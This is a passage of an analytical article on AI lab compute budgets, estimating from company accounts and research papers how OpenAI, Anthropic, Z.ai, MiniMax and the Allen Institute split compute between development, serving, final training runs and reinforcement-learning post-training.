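| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion | 3% |
| Total | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion | 51% |

Cape Fear Advisors also calculate the 81% in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Zitron thinks the R&D payments most likely cover training OpenAI's models. They would also cover experiments and data generation, since OpenAI runs those on rented chips too.

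The payments to Microsoft probably cover nearly all of OpenAI's compute for 2025. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 amount, which puts 2025 at around $17 billion. Applying the Microsoft percentages to the 2024 accounts gives $4.3 billion for development and $2.1 billion for serving, close to Epoch AI's figures of $5 billion and $2 billion.

Of the $17.2 billion, OpenAI booked 62% under R&D, 35% under cost of revenue and 3% under sales and marketing. If the sales and marketing payments were for free users, serving took 38%, whereas Epoch AI described the 2025 split as roughly even.

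One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI books some serving as R&D. ChatGPT has far more free users than paying ones, and $0.53 billion looks low for serving all the free users, so the rest of their cost must be in another line. It could be in cost of revenue, in which case the 38% already includes it. Serving would have to account for about $2 billion, or 19%, of the R&D payments for the split to be even. The published figures neither support that nor rule it out.

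Serving on other suppliers' chips can't account for the whole gap. OpenAI's cost of revenue included $1.45 billion that did not go to Microsoft. Even if all of it had paid for serving on those chips, serving's share would have been only 43%. Any development work on the same chips would lower that share.

Counting the chips Microsoft itself uses to serve OpenAI's models does close the gap. OpenAI probably doesn't pay for those chips, which would increase its compute by up to about 25%. If they cost the same per unit as the compute it pays for, the upper end is worth $4.3 billion a year. Serving would then be $10.9 billion out of $21.5 billion, or 51%.

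The arithmetic fits, but it doesn't prove that Epoch AI meant those chips. It may have relied on projections. It projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on development compute in 2025, and the payments to Microsoft alone were $1.6 billion more than that. Or it may have meant a split of chips, which need not match a split of dollars.

OpenAI also owes Microsoft part of its revenue, which press reports have put at 20%. On revenue of $13.07 billion, that would be $2.6 billion. If OpenAI includes this payment in its $6.05 billion cost of revenue, only about $3.4 billion of that cost was for chips, and development's share of the compute rises to 73%.

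The development share relevant to estimating OpenAI's largest run was therefore between 62% and 73% of 2025 spending. An even split that counts Microsoft's own chips would be wrong for this estimate even if it were accurate, because OpenAI cannot move those chips to training.

### Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax, two Chinese labs, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to their prospectuses, in 2024 Z.ai had revenue of about 312 million yuan and spent about 2.2 billion yuan on R&D, while MiniMax had revenue of about $31 million and spent about $189 million on R&D.

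These figures put a ceiling on serving's share of compute spending. Z.ai's gross margin of 56% implies a cost of revenue of about 137 million yuan. If all of that was compute, and compute made up only half of R&D spending, serving would have taken 11% of Z.ai's compute spending. MiniMax's gross margin of 12% implies a cost of revenue of about $27 million, and the same assumptions give 22%. Both assumptions probably overstate serving's share, so the real shares should be lower.

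The ceilings cover only what the companies booked as cost of revenue. MiniMax runs consumer apps with many users who pay nothing, and some of the cost of serving them may be booked under another line. Z.ai earned most of its 2024 revenue by installing models on its customers' own machines. Z.ai doesn't pay for that compute, so its accounts understate how much its models run. But the accounts correctly show how Z.ai uses its own chips, which limits its training.

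### Google's and Meta's older figures

Before any of these accounts were public, people who wanted a split between training and inference usually cited Google or Meta, which had published figures for their whole fleets. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports how much energy Google used for machine learning during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each year, about three-fifths went to inference and two-fifths to training. *Sustainable AI* (Carole-Jean Wu and colleagues, 2022) divides the power capacity of Meta's AI infrastructure into 10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference.

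Both fleets existed mainly to run products for billions of people, such as search, translation, advertising and the ranking of posts, so neither figure describes a frontier lab. The training share is also misleading because companies constantly retrain recommender systems on fresh data, which has little to do with building a large language model.

Company fleets still mix the two kinds of work. Suppose half of a company's chips run recommender systems and spend 70% of their time on inference, while the other half belong to a frontier lab and spend 34% of their time on it. The fleet-wide figure would be 52%, which is wrong for both halves. Epoch AI assigns Meta's lab roughly half of Meta's running compute, so an even split is plausible.

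Google and Meta also divided their fleets by type of computation, so a chip generating synthetic data for the next model counts as inference, even though a company's accounts would list it under R&D.

The table puts the figures side by side. Only the Anthropic and OpenAI rows describe frontier labs.

| Company and period | Development | Serving | What the figures measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
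| OpenAI, 2024 | 71% | 29% | Estimated spending on compute | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 62% | 38% | Payments to Microsoft: R&D, against cost of revenue plus sales and marketing | Leaked audited accounts, from Zitron |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% | Spending on compute; development includes internal use, serving includes free users | Prospectus, with estimates by Tom's Hardware |
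| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% | As above | As above |
| Z.ai, 2024 | At least 89% | At most 11% | Half of R&D, against all cost of revenue | Prospectus, with the assumptions above |
| MiniMax, 2024 | At least 78% | At most 22% | As above | As above |
| Google, 2019–2021 | 40% (training) | 60% (inference) | Energy, whole company | Patterson and colleagues |
| Meta, published 2022 | 30% (training and experiments) | 70% (inference) | Power capacity, whole company | Carole-Jean Wu and colleagues |

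The share of compute spending that goes to development seems to have fallen at OpenAI and risen at Anthropic. OpenAI's share fell from about 71% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, if its payments to Microsoft contain no revenue share. Anthropic's cost of revenue fell from 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 to 27% a year later, which suggests that development's share rose. Because the labs differ, one lab's split shouldn't be applied to another.

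### Where the method goes wrong

Company accounts can show development's share of spending, but its share of chip-hours could be very different. Suppose Anthropic's short-term chips in the third quarter cost twice as much per hour as its other chips. The $5.0 billion spent on them, about half of the quarter's compute spending, would then have bought about a third of the chip-hours. If those chips had done all of the serving and nothing else, an outsider reading the accounts would put development at 49%, although it had about 66% of the chip-hours.

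Development's share of FLOP would also differ from its share of spending. If development ran its chips at three times the utilization of serving, and chips cost the same for both, 66% of the spending would perform 85% of the FLOP. Using that 85% as the share of chips in the identity would count utilization twice, because the identity already has a separate term for it.

Internal use is harder to correct for. Anthropic's staff run Claude on chips that the company could otherwise use for training, and the accounts combine the cost with other R&D spending. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of this use, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. It grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

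As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic's personnel expenses in April were $100 million, enough to pay 4,000 people $300,000 a year each. That headcount is plausible for the spring, since TheZvi gives about 5,300 for the end of September. Growth of 250-fold in eight months is about a doubling every month, which would turn $100 million in April into about $3.2 billion in September, measured at customer prices. At the first half's ratio of about 15 cents of serving cost per dollar of revenue, the chips would have cost about $470 million, or 14% of an average month's compute spending in the third quarter.

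The 14% could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because the April figure is a guess and the growth was surely uneven. But on the same assumptions, internal use would have been well under 1% of the total in January. Treating all of Anthropic's R&D compute as available for experiments and training would therefore have been nearly right at the start of 2026 but might be badly wrong by the autumn.

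Even an exact figure for internal use wouldn't settle how much of that use counts as development. Anthropic's staff use Claude to run experiments, process training data and automate evaluations, which is clearly development. They also use it in sales and operations, as they would ordinary office software. Rai's figures include both kinds of use.

How serving through partners distorts the accounts depends on the contract. Hindustan Times reports that 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic books the fee under sales and marketing. These fees grew by $2.7 billion over the year, more than Anthropic's entire cost of revenue. If a quarter of that growth paid for chips that partners run, and Anthropic left those chips out of its compute total, the ceiling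 on serving would rise from 34% to 38%.

Serving and development also overlap across companies. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms of service brought in 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue, and Mint notes that they probably include rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's accounts record the compute behind those answers as serving, although the rivals used it for development, so an estimate of the industry's development compute based on company accounts would miss it.

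## Separating the final training run from other development work

Development made up 62 to 73% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, but much of that money probably went to work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI has estimated the final runs' share of development spending at three companies. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models and data, has measured the share for its own models.

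### What the other work consists of

Labs usually test a new data mixture on a small model first. To predict how a large model will perform, they train a series of models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results and extend it. They may also rehearse the final run at large scale, in what are called derisking runs, using the planned software and settings to find faults while they are still easy to fix. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on how OpenAI made that model, quotes the team as saying it had "a number of very large de-risking runs".

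Labs also spend compute on evaluation (testing saved copies of a model as it trains), runs that crash, and finished models they decide not to release.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs for the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The average development run used about 0.56 megawatt-hours of electricity, while the largest model's final run used 230 megawatt-hours.

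The line between experiments and the final run isn't always clear. OpenAI's research chief told Big Technology that the company often stops its foundation models partway through training, analyzes them and restarts them. If it restarts from an earlier saved copy, it discards the training done since that copy was saved. A compute estimate based on the number of chips and days includes this discarded work, which an estimate based on parameters and tokens leaves out.

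*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, illustrates how much the two methods can differ. It puts the main run of the 70-billion-parameter model at about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures, downtime and early performance problems. It also estimates that, with a working setup, the same training would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 8.8 million chip-hours, or 47% more.

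### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI based its estimate on investor documents that The Information and The New York Times had reported on. According to these documents, OpenAI's compute costs for 2024 included $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost amortized, or spread in the accounts, over "multiple years". OpenAI must therefore have spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for all development compute.

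The $5 billion total is uncertain. It would be $4 billion with no spreading and $6 billion with a three-year spread. The documents also date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. OpenAI's audited accounts suggest about $4.3 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs. For most models it estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. For GPT-4.5 it had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, so it multiplied chips, time and price. The range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s comes from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another analyst's estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, and Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives

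$$63{,}000\ \text{chips} \times 122\ \text{days} \times 24\ \text{hours} \times \$2.12 \approx \$390\ \text{million}$$

Epoch AI's own estimate of the run's cost is about $400 million. Its ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles. If the three inputs vary independently, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between about $205 million and $750 million.

The other models were much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o took 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, which would cost roughly $15 million to $75 million at 40% utilization and the same price. It estimated 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP for Sora Turbo, a video model, and assumed that turning existing models into reasoning models such as o1 added 1 to 30% of the original model's compute.

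The final runs together came to about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion in development spending. GPT-4.5 alone accounted for about 8% of that spending, so the result depends mostly on one model. The total share would be 12% if development spending were $4 billion and 8% if it were $6 billion.

The result also depends on which release dates are counted. A lab uses the compute for a model some months before releasing it, so Epoch AI matched 2024 spending to models released between roughly April 2024 and March 2025. Counting only 2024 releases would have left out GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, and lowered the share to about 2%.

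OpenAI's share may have been lower in 2025, since GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. If the two runs cost about the same per FLOP, GPT-5 accounted for less than about 4.5% of the $9 billion that Epoch AI projected for the year's development compute. This figure excludes OpenAI's other 2025 releases, and GPT-5 may have cost more per FLOP if reinforcement learning made up more of its training.

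### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, whose prospectuses state their spending on development compute. They again assumed a one-quarter lag between spending and release.

| Lab | Development compute | Spending period | Models released in | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $5 billion | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | 22.6% |
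| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu started with an estimate of each released model's training FLOP, including post-training. They converted it to chip-hours using the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization, and then to dollars. Where a lab released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

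A pretraining run of 3e24 FLOP on H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP per second, takes 3.7 million chip-hours at 23% utilization and costs $7.8 million at $2.12 per chip-hour. The same run costs $3.6 million at the cheap end of Denain and Wu's ranges (35% utilization and $1.50 per chip-hour) and $16.9 million at the expensive end (15% and $3.00).

Denain and Wu combined these uncertainties in a simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw picks a utilization and a price at random, along with FLOP counts for the models whose training compute the lab did not disclose, and then calculates the final runs' share. Within a draw, every model gets the same price and the same utilization for each kind of training, because they think these depend mostly on market conditions and the period. This widens the intervals, because if each model had its own random price, a guess that was too high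 for one model would partly cancel a guess that was too low for another.

MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. MiniMax did not publish enough about it for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu gave its cost a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, but revenue is weak evidence for training cost. With the other models at their median cost, MiniMax's share would be about 16% at the low end of the Hailuo range and 48% at the high end.

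Leaving out the whole Hailuo family gives a share of 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. This understates the share for the remaining models, because the $141 million still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. If a third of the $141 million went to Hailuo, matching its share of revenue, the remaining models' final runs would account for about 18% of the rest.

Z.ai's 12.3% share is probably too high, for a different reason. Its disclosed spending covers only fees to outside compute suppliers, but the company also owns and leases some hardware. Counting that hardware would increase total development compute and lower the share.

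### How much weight the three shares can bear

Measuring in FLOP instead of dollars would raise all three shares if final runs use chips more efficiently than other development work does. Suppose final runs have twice the utilization of other work, at the same price per chip-hour. OpenAI's share would then rise from 9.6% of dollars to 17.5% of FLOP, Z.ai's from 12.3% to 22%, and MiniMax's from 22.6% to 37%. Final runs would make up half of OpenAI's development FLOP only if their utilization were more than nine times that of other work, which is hard to believe. At MiniMax, 3.4 times would be enough.

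The estimates count only released models as final runs. If a lab trained a very large model but never released it, the cost appears under other development work. This makes sense for estimating what a released model cost, but it could leave out the lab's largest run. Denain and Wu also left out models that a lab served to customers without a public release. They think this matters little, because such models were probably released models with a little extra training.

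Each share also covers several runs, so it is an upper limit on the largest run's share. At its median cost estimate, Hailuo 02 would be MiniMax's largest run, with about 13% of development spending.

A bigger weakness is that each estimate covers a single year. A lab may train a very large model one year and mostly smaller ones the next, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2024 and 2025. Data from three companies, covering one year each, support the claim that final runs usually use less than half of development compute, but are too limited to justify treating 10% as a constant.

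### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu suggest a reason the shares might differ between labs. A lab at the frontier has many plausible research directions and must run experiments to find out which work. A lab behind the frontier can read the publications, hear the rumors, train on the outputs of the leader's models, or just learn that something is possible. It should therefore need fewer experiments and can put a larger share of its development compute into final runs.

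MiniMax fits this prediction. It had the highest share, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai, which was also behind OpenAI, had nearly the same share as OpenAI. Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which is slight evidence that Z.ai trained on Claude's outputs too. Denain and Wu give this little weight, since a model could learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

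MiniMax's high share for final training runs is also weak evidence that it saved on language-model experiments by copying OpenAI or Anthropic. The high share comes mainly from one expensive video model, Hailuo, and without it MiniMax's share is close to those of the other two companies.

AI developers do copy each other's advances. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure model, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. But Epoch AI doubts that copying replaces most experiments, partly because MiniMax and Z.ai still spent far more on experiments than on final runs. Followers also have to work out which details matter, and the leading labs can copy the followers in turn.

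Even with precise figures, the final runs' share of compute would be a poor test of the hypothesis. Training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute needed for both the final run and the experiments, and if both shrink by the same factor, the share doesn't change. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. And when a follower trains on Claude's answers, the follower's total leaves out the compute used to produce them, which makes its final runs' share look larger even if it ran as many experiments as before.

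Differences in budget also complicate the comparison. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on development compute as MiniMax. A competitive model has some minimum cost, which may take up a larger part of a small lab's budget whether or not the lab copies anyone. A better test would follow one lab over several years as it approached the frontier, but no such data exist yet.

### What the Allen Institute measured

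The Allen Institute's figures are direct counts of chip-hours, so they don't depend on an assumed price or utilization rate, two of the largest guesses in Epoch AI's method. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the compute used to develop Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The project used 8.34 million H100-hours, of which the final runs took 1.49 million, or 17.8%. The other 82.2% went to hyperparameter searches (tests of settings such as the learning rate), data experiments, failed runs and similar work.

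| Stage of Olmo 3 | All chip-hours | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 31.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 2.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 7.1% |
| Preference optimization | 67,000 | 2,000 | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 8.2% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 17.8% |

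Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected data after the main pretraining, and preference optimization trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In both stages, the final run was small, but the team tried many candidates before choosing one. Pretraining has the highest share because its final runs were long. The largest, for the 32-billion-parameter model, took 1.05 million chip-hours, or 12.6% of the project's total.

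These totals leave out synthetic data generation, which ran on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer. Including it, based on estimated energy use, would lower the final runs' share to about 16%.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell report that work outside the final runs grew from about 50% of total compute in the earlier OLMo project to 82%. The growth was larger than that, because the earlier share was below 50%. The 2025 paper on the earlier project gives 459 megawatt-hours for development and 913 for final runs, so development used one-third of the total energy. Its share of chip-hours was about 41%. The 2025 paper also counts some unreleased models as final runs. Counting them as development instead, to match Epoch AI's definition, raises development's share of energy from one-third to 40%.

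Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of stages. The earlier project had one main cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six, each with its own data and settings to choose. The extra stages surely explain part of the growth, but they can't explain all of it. Even within pretraining, 68.5% of Olmo 3's chip-hours went to work outside the final runs, a far larger share than in the whole earlier project.

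They also point out that 82.2% falls within the 77 to 90% range that Denain and Wu's estimates imply. The agreement is encouraging because the methods have almost nothing in common. But the Allen Institute is a research nonprofit and has reasons to run experiments that a company might skip. It is also a follower in the sense of the previous section, with access to everything other labs publish, yet it spent more than four-fifths of its chip-hours outside the final runs. This is some evidence against the idea that followers can skip most experiments.

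### What job logs from one cluster record

Other evidence, however, seems to suggest that pretraining can take most of a development cluster's compute. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) analyzed every job that ran between March and August 2023 on Seren and Kalos, two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. Together the clusters had 4,704 Nvidia A100 chips. Pretraining took 69.5% of the chip time on Seren and 94.0% on Kalos. On Kalos, evaluation made up 92.9% of the jobs but took only 0.8% of the chip time.

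However, the pretraining category in this log includes much more than final runs. Hu and colleagues sorted jobs by the division that submitted them and by details such as their names, so a scaling test, a rehearsal and an abandoned model could all count as pretraining. One of the larger jobs trained a 104-billion-parameter model while the training software was still under development, and it lost a lot of progress when it had to reload saved copies. A month later the lab trained a 123-billion-parameter model much more smoothly. Both count as pretraining in the log, regardless of what the lab later did with them.

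Pretraining and mid-training, including their experiments, took 79% of Olmo 3's total chip-hours, but the final runs of those stages took only 16%. The 79% figure is close to the share recorded on the Shanghai clusters.

Data from a single cluster also covers only the work that the lab chose to run there. On Kalos, jobs that used at least 256 chips took more than 96% of the chip time. Fine-tuning and work on multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) ran on Seren, and the lab served its models from a separate cluster. Pretraining's share was almost 25 percentage points higher on Kalos than on Seren. Company accounts cover every cluster for a full year, so they also include clusters full of small experiments and months with no large run.

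Pretraining's share of compute also depends on the year the log covers. Reinforcement learning took much less of a typical lab's compute in 2023 than it does now, so pretraining's share would probably be smaller in a log from 2026.

The final status of a job is a poor guide to whether the run was useful. At Shanghai, jobs that ran to completion used only 20 to 30% of the chip time. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster on which a Japanese team developed medical language models between June 2024 and March 2025, and reports that canceled jobs took 73.5% of the occupied chip time. Most of that time was not necessarily wasted. The paper explains that it is often hard to know in advance how many steps a large run needs, and a team can stop a job once the model is good enough and keep the result. A long pretraining run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy also produces a series of failed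 jobs, although most of the work survives.

The logs are more useful on efficiency. On the Japanese cluster, jobs on 17 to 32 servers kept their chips busy for a median of 98.4% of the time. At Shanghai, a typical evaluation job on a coding test used the chip for about half of its duration and spent the rest loading the model, preparing data and checking the answers. A busy chip may still do little useful arithmetic, so these percentages aren't the utilization term in the run-size identity. But they support the view that small jobs waste more chip time than large runs, and that final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars or chip-hours.

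### Recent disclosures

Most technical reports still give only the compute used for the final run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is unusually clear about what its figure leaves out. It lists about 53,000 chip-hours for the stages that led to the released model and states that this excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches, but it does not say how much compute those used.

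Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data. Anthropic's prospectus has not helped much in separating the final training run from other development work. Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Epoch AI still cited its 2024 figure for OpenAI when it published its estimates of the labs' chips in September 2026.

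Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research and development about 12%.

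Neither percentage separates final runs from experiments, since safety work and AI-driven research could each include both. But they suggest that Anthropic can sort its compute by purpose, at least roughly, so it could probably estimate the final runs' share as well. A figure for one week would be hard to interpret because it would be high if a large run was under way and close to zero if not. An outsider would need at least a year of weekly figures to compare Anthropic with the three companies that Epoch AI studied.

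## Deciding what counts as one run: pretraining, post-training and generated data

The previous section treated a model's pretraining and post-training as one final run. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, so leaving post-training out changed the size of a run by only about 1%.

Labs have since found ways to put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and they often repeat it on the same pretrained model for several releases. "The largest run" can now mean the pretraining alone, everything that went into one release, or everything a lab has built on one pretrained model.

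### One step of reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and the software adjusts the model's parameters (its weights). A step of reinforcement learning has more parts. The model receives a batch of problems, such as math questions or programming tasks, and generates several attempts at each. A grader then scores the attempts. The grader can be a simple program that checks the final answer, or another language model that judges the reasoning. The software then updates the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch.

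Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, write the cost as

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{learning}} + C_{\text{reward}}$$

where search is generating the attempts, learning is updating the weights and reward is grading. Generating attempts is inference, and so is grading when a model does it.

Inference doesn't always take more FLOP than training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses this accounting, and adds another two if a reference model also processes the token. If a lab trains once on every token it generates, uses no reference model and grades with a simple program, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP.

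Wilhelm and Kao found something similar in small experiments. When a simple program graded a 3-billion-parameter model's attempts, the runs with the best training scores used about 72% of their FLOP for updates. That share fell to about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model did the grading, so most of the compute went to inference. They generated only two attempts per problem, and the proportions at frontier labs may be quite different.

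In chip time, generation takes a much larger share, because the chips often wait for data from memory, as they do in serving. Suppose chips reach 5% utilization when generating and 30% when updating. Generation's share of the chip time is then

$$\frac{2/0.05}{2/0.05 + 6/0.30} = \frac{40}{60} \approx 67\%$$

Generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but takes two-thirds of the time, and utilization for the whole step is 8/60, or 13%. If the lab generates four tokens for every one it trains on, perhaps because it drops problems that the model always or never solves, generation takes 89% of the time and utilization falls to 8%.

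Both results lie within the 5 to 20% range in the main text of Denain and Wu's article, but only the second fits the 1 to 10% range in its appendix. If we take the geometric mean of each range, and of the 15 to 35% they assume for pretraining, a chip-hour of reinforcement learning does 44% as much arithmetic as a chip-hour of pretraining using the main text's range, and 14% as much using the appendix's. If a lab divided its chip-hours equally between the two stages, reinforcement learning would therefore account for 30% of the FLOP using the main text's range, but 12% using the appendix's.

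Anyone using the run-size identity should therefore apply it to each stage separately and add the results. For example, a lab might pretrain on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 30% utilization, then run reinforcement learning on the same chips for 45 days at 10%. The two stages would use 2.3e26 and 0.4e26 FLOP, for a total of 2.7e26. Assuming 30% utilization for all 135 days would give 3.5e26, which is 29% too high.

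### How much compute post-training takes

Most public figures for the ratio of post-training to pretraining are developers' own claims, and they use different units.

xAI has made the boldest claim. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at pretraining scale on its 200,000-chip cluster, and it showed a chart in which the two stages used about the same compute. It gave no FLOP or chip-hours. If the chart compared chip-hours, reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP was probably well below half.

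DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models, has given more exact figures. It reported about 2.66 million H800-hours for pretraining its V3 model and 147,000, or 5.5% as many, for turning V3 into the reasoning model R1. But R1's own training took only 41,000 of those 147,000 hours, or 1.5% of the pretraining total. Most of the rest went to R1-Zero, an experimental model whose outputs DeepSeek used in preparing R1's training data. So even with exact chip-hours, the ratio depends on whether R1-Zero counts as part of the run. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek said that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

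OpenAI has described growth without giving a ratio. It said that o1's performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning, and in April 2025 it said that o3 had used roughly ten times as much training compute as o1, probably referring to reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI assumed a ratio of 1 to 30% for o1, so ten times that would be 10 to 300%, a range too wide to be much use.

| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Unit | Basis |
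|---|---|---|---|
| Most language models before late 2024 | About 1% | Compute | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5% or 5.5% | Chip-hours | Developer's figures |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 10% | Cost | Developer's claim |
| Olmo 3 | 10% | Chip-hours | Developer's count |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Not stated | Developer's claim |

The Olmo 3 figure compares the final runs in the Allen Institute's 2026 accounts and counts mid-training as pretraining. Across all the work on Olmo 3, including experiments, post-training took 27% as many chip-hours as pretraining. Reinforcement learning may therefore make up a larger share of a lab's development compute than of the compute for its final runs.

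*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its newest flagship model, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no compute figure for any of them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", which could refer to training, testing or both.

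Reinforcement learning probably can't replace pretraining altogether. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how best to divide a fixed compute budget between the two. Among its models with 20 million parameters, those pretrained on more data tended to have a higher ceiling on what reinforcement learning could achieve. These models are too small to establish the best ratio for a frontier lab, but the result is a reason to count both stages as part of one training run.

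### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation. GPT-5 broke that pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become the better use of compute, but OpenAI couldn't yet do it at GPT-4.5's scale.

Epoch AI thinks that tripling post-training compute, which was much smaller to begin with, helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

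OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and had not run the experiments needed to do either. Reinforcement learning needs high-quality problems and a lot of testing, and every test takes longer on a larger model. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

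Lower serving costs may also have been a factor. Epoch AI is unsure how much they mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it, a process called distillation.

This account also explains how OpenAI's development compute could grow while its final run shrank, since making the new methods work took many experiments.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on an outsider's reading of OpenAI's motives. Grok 4 offers some support for the idea that scale alone was not enough. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements the other labs had.

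More generally, the largest run no longer reliably produced the best model. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while compute for the largest models was growing fivefold a year. A forecast of a lab's largest run may therefore not predict its best model's training compute.

### Checking the prediction against GPT-6 Astra

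In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute had been growing as fast as tenfold every four months, which was possible only because it had been so small. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, OpenAI could scale post-training further only by enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of pretraining data or of problems for reinforcement learning might prevent this.

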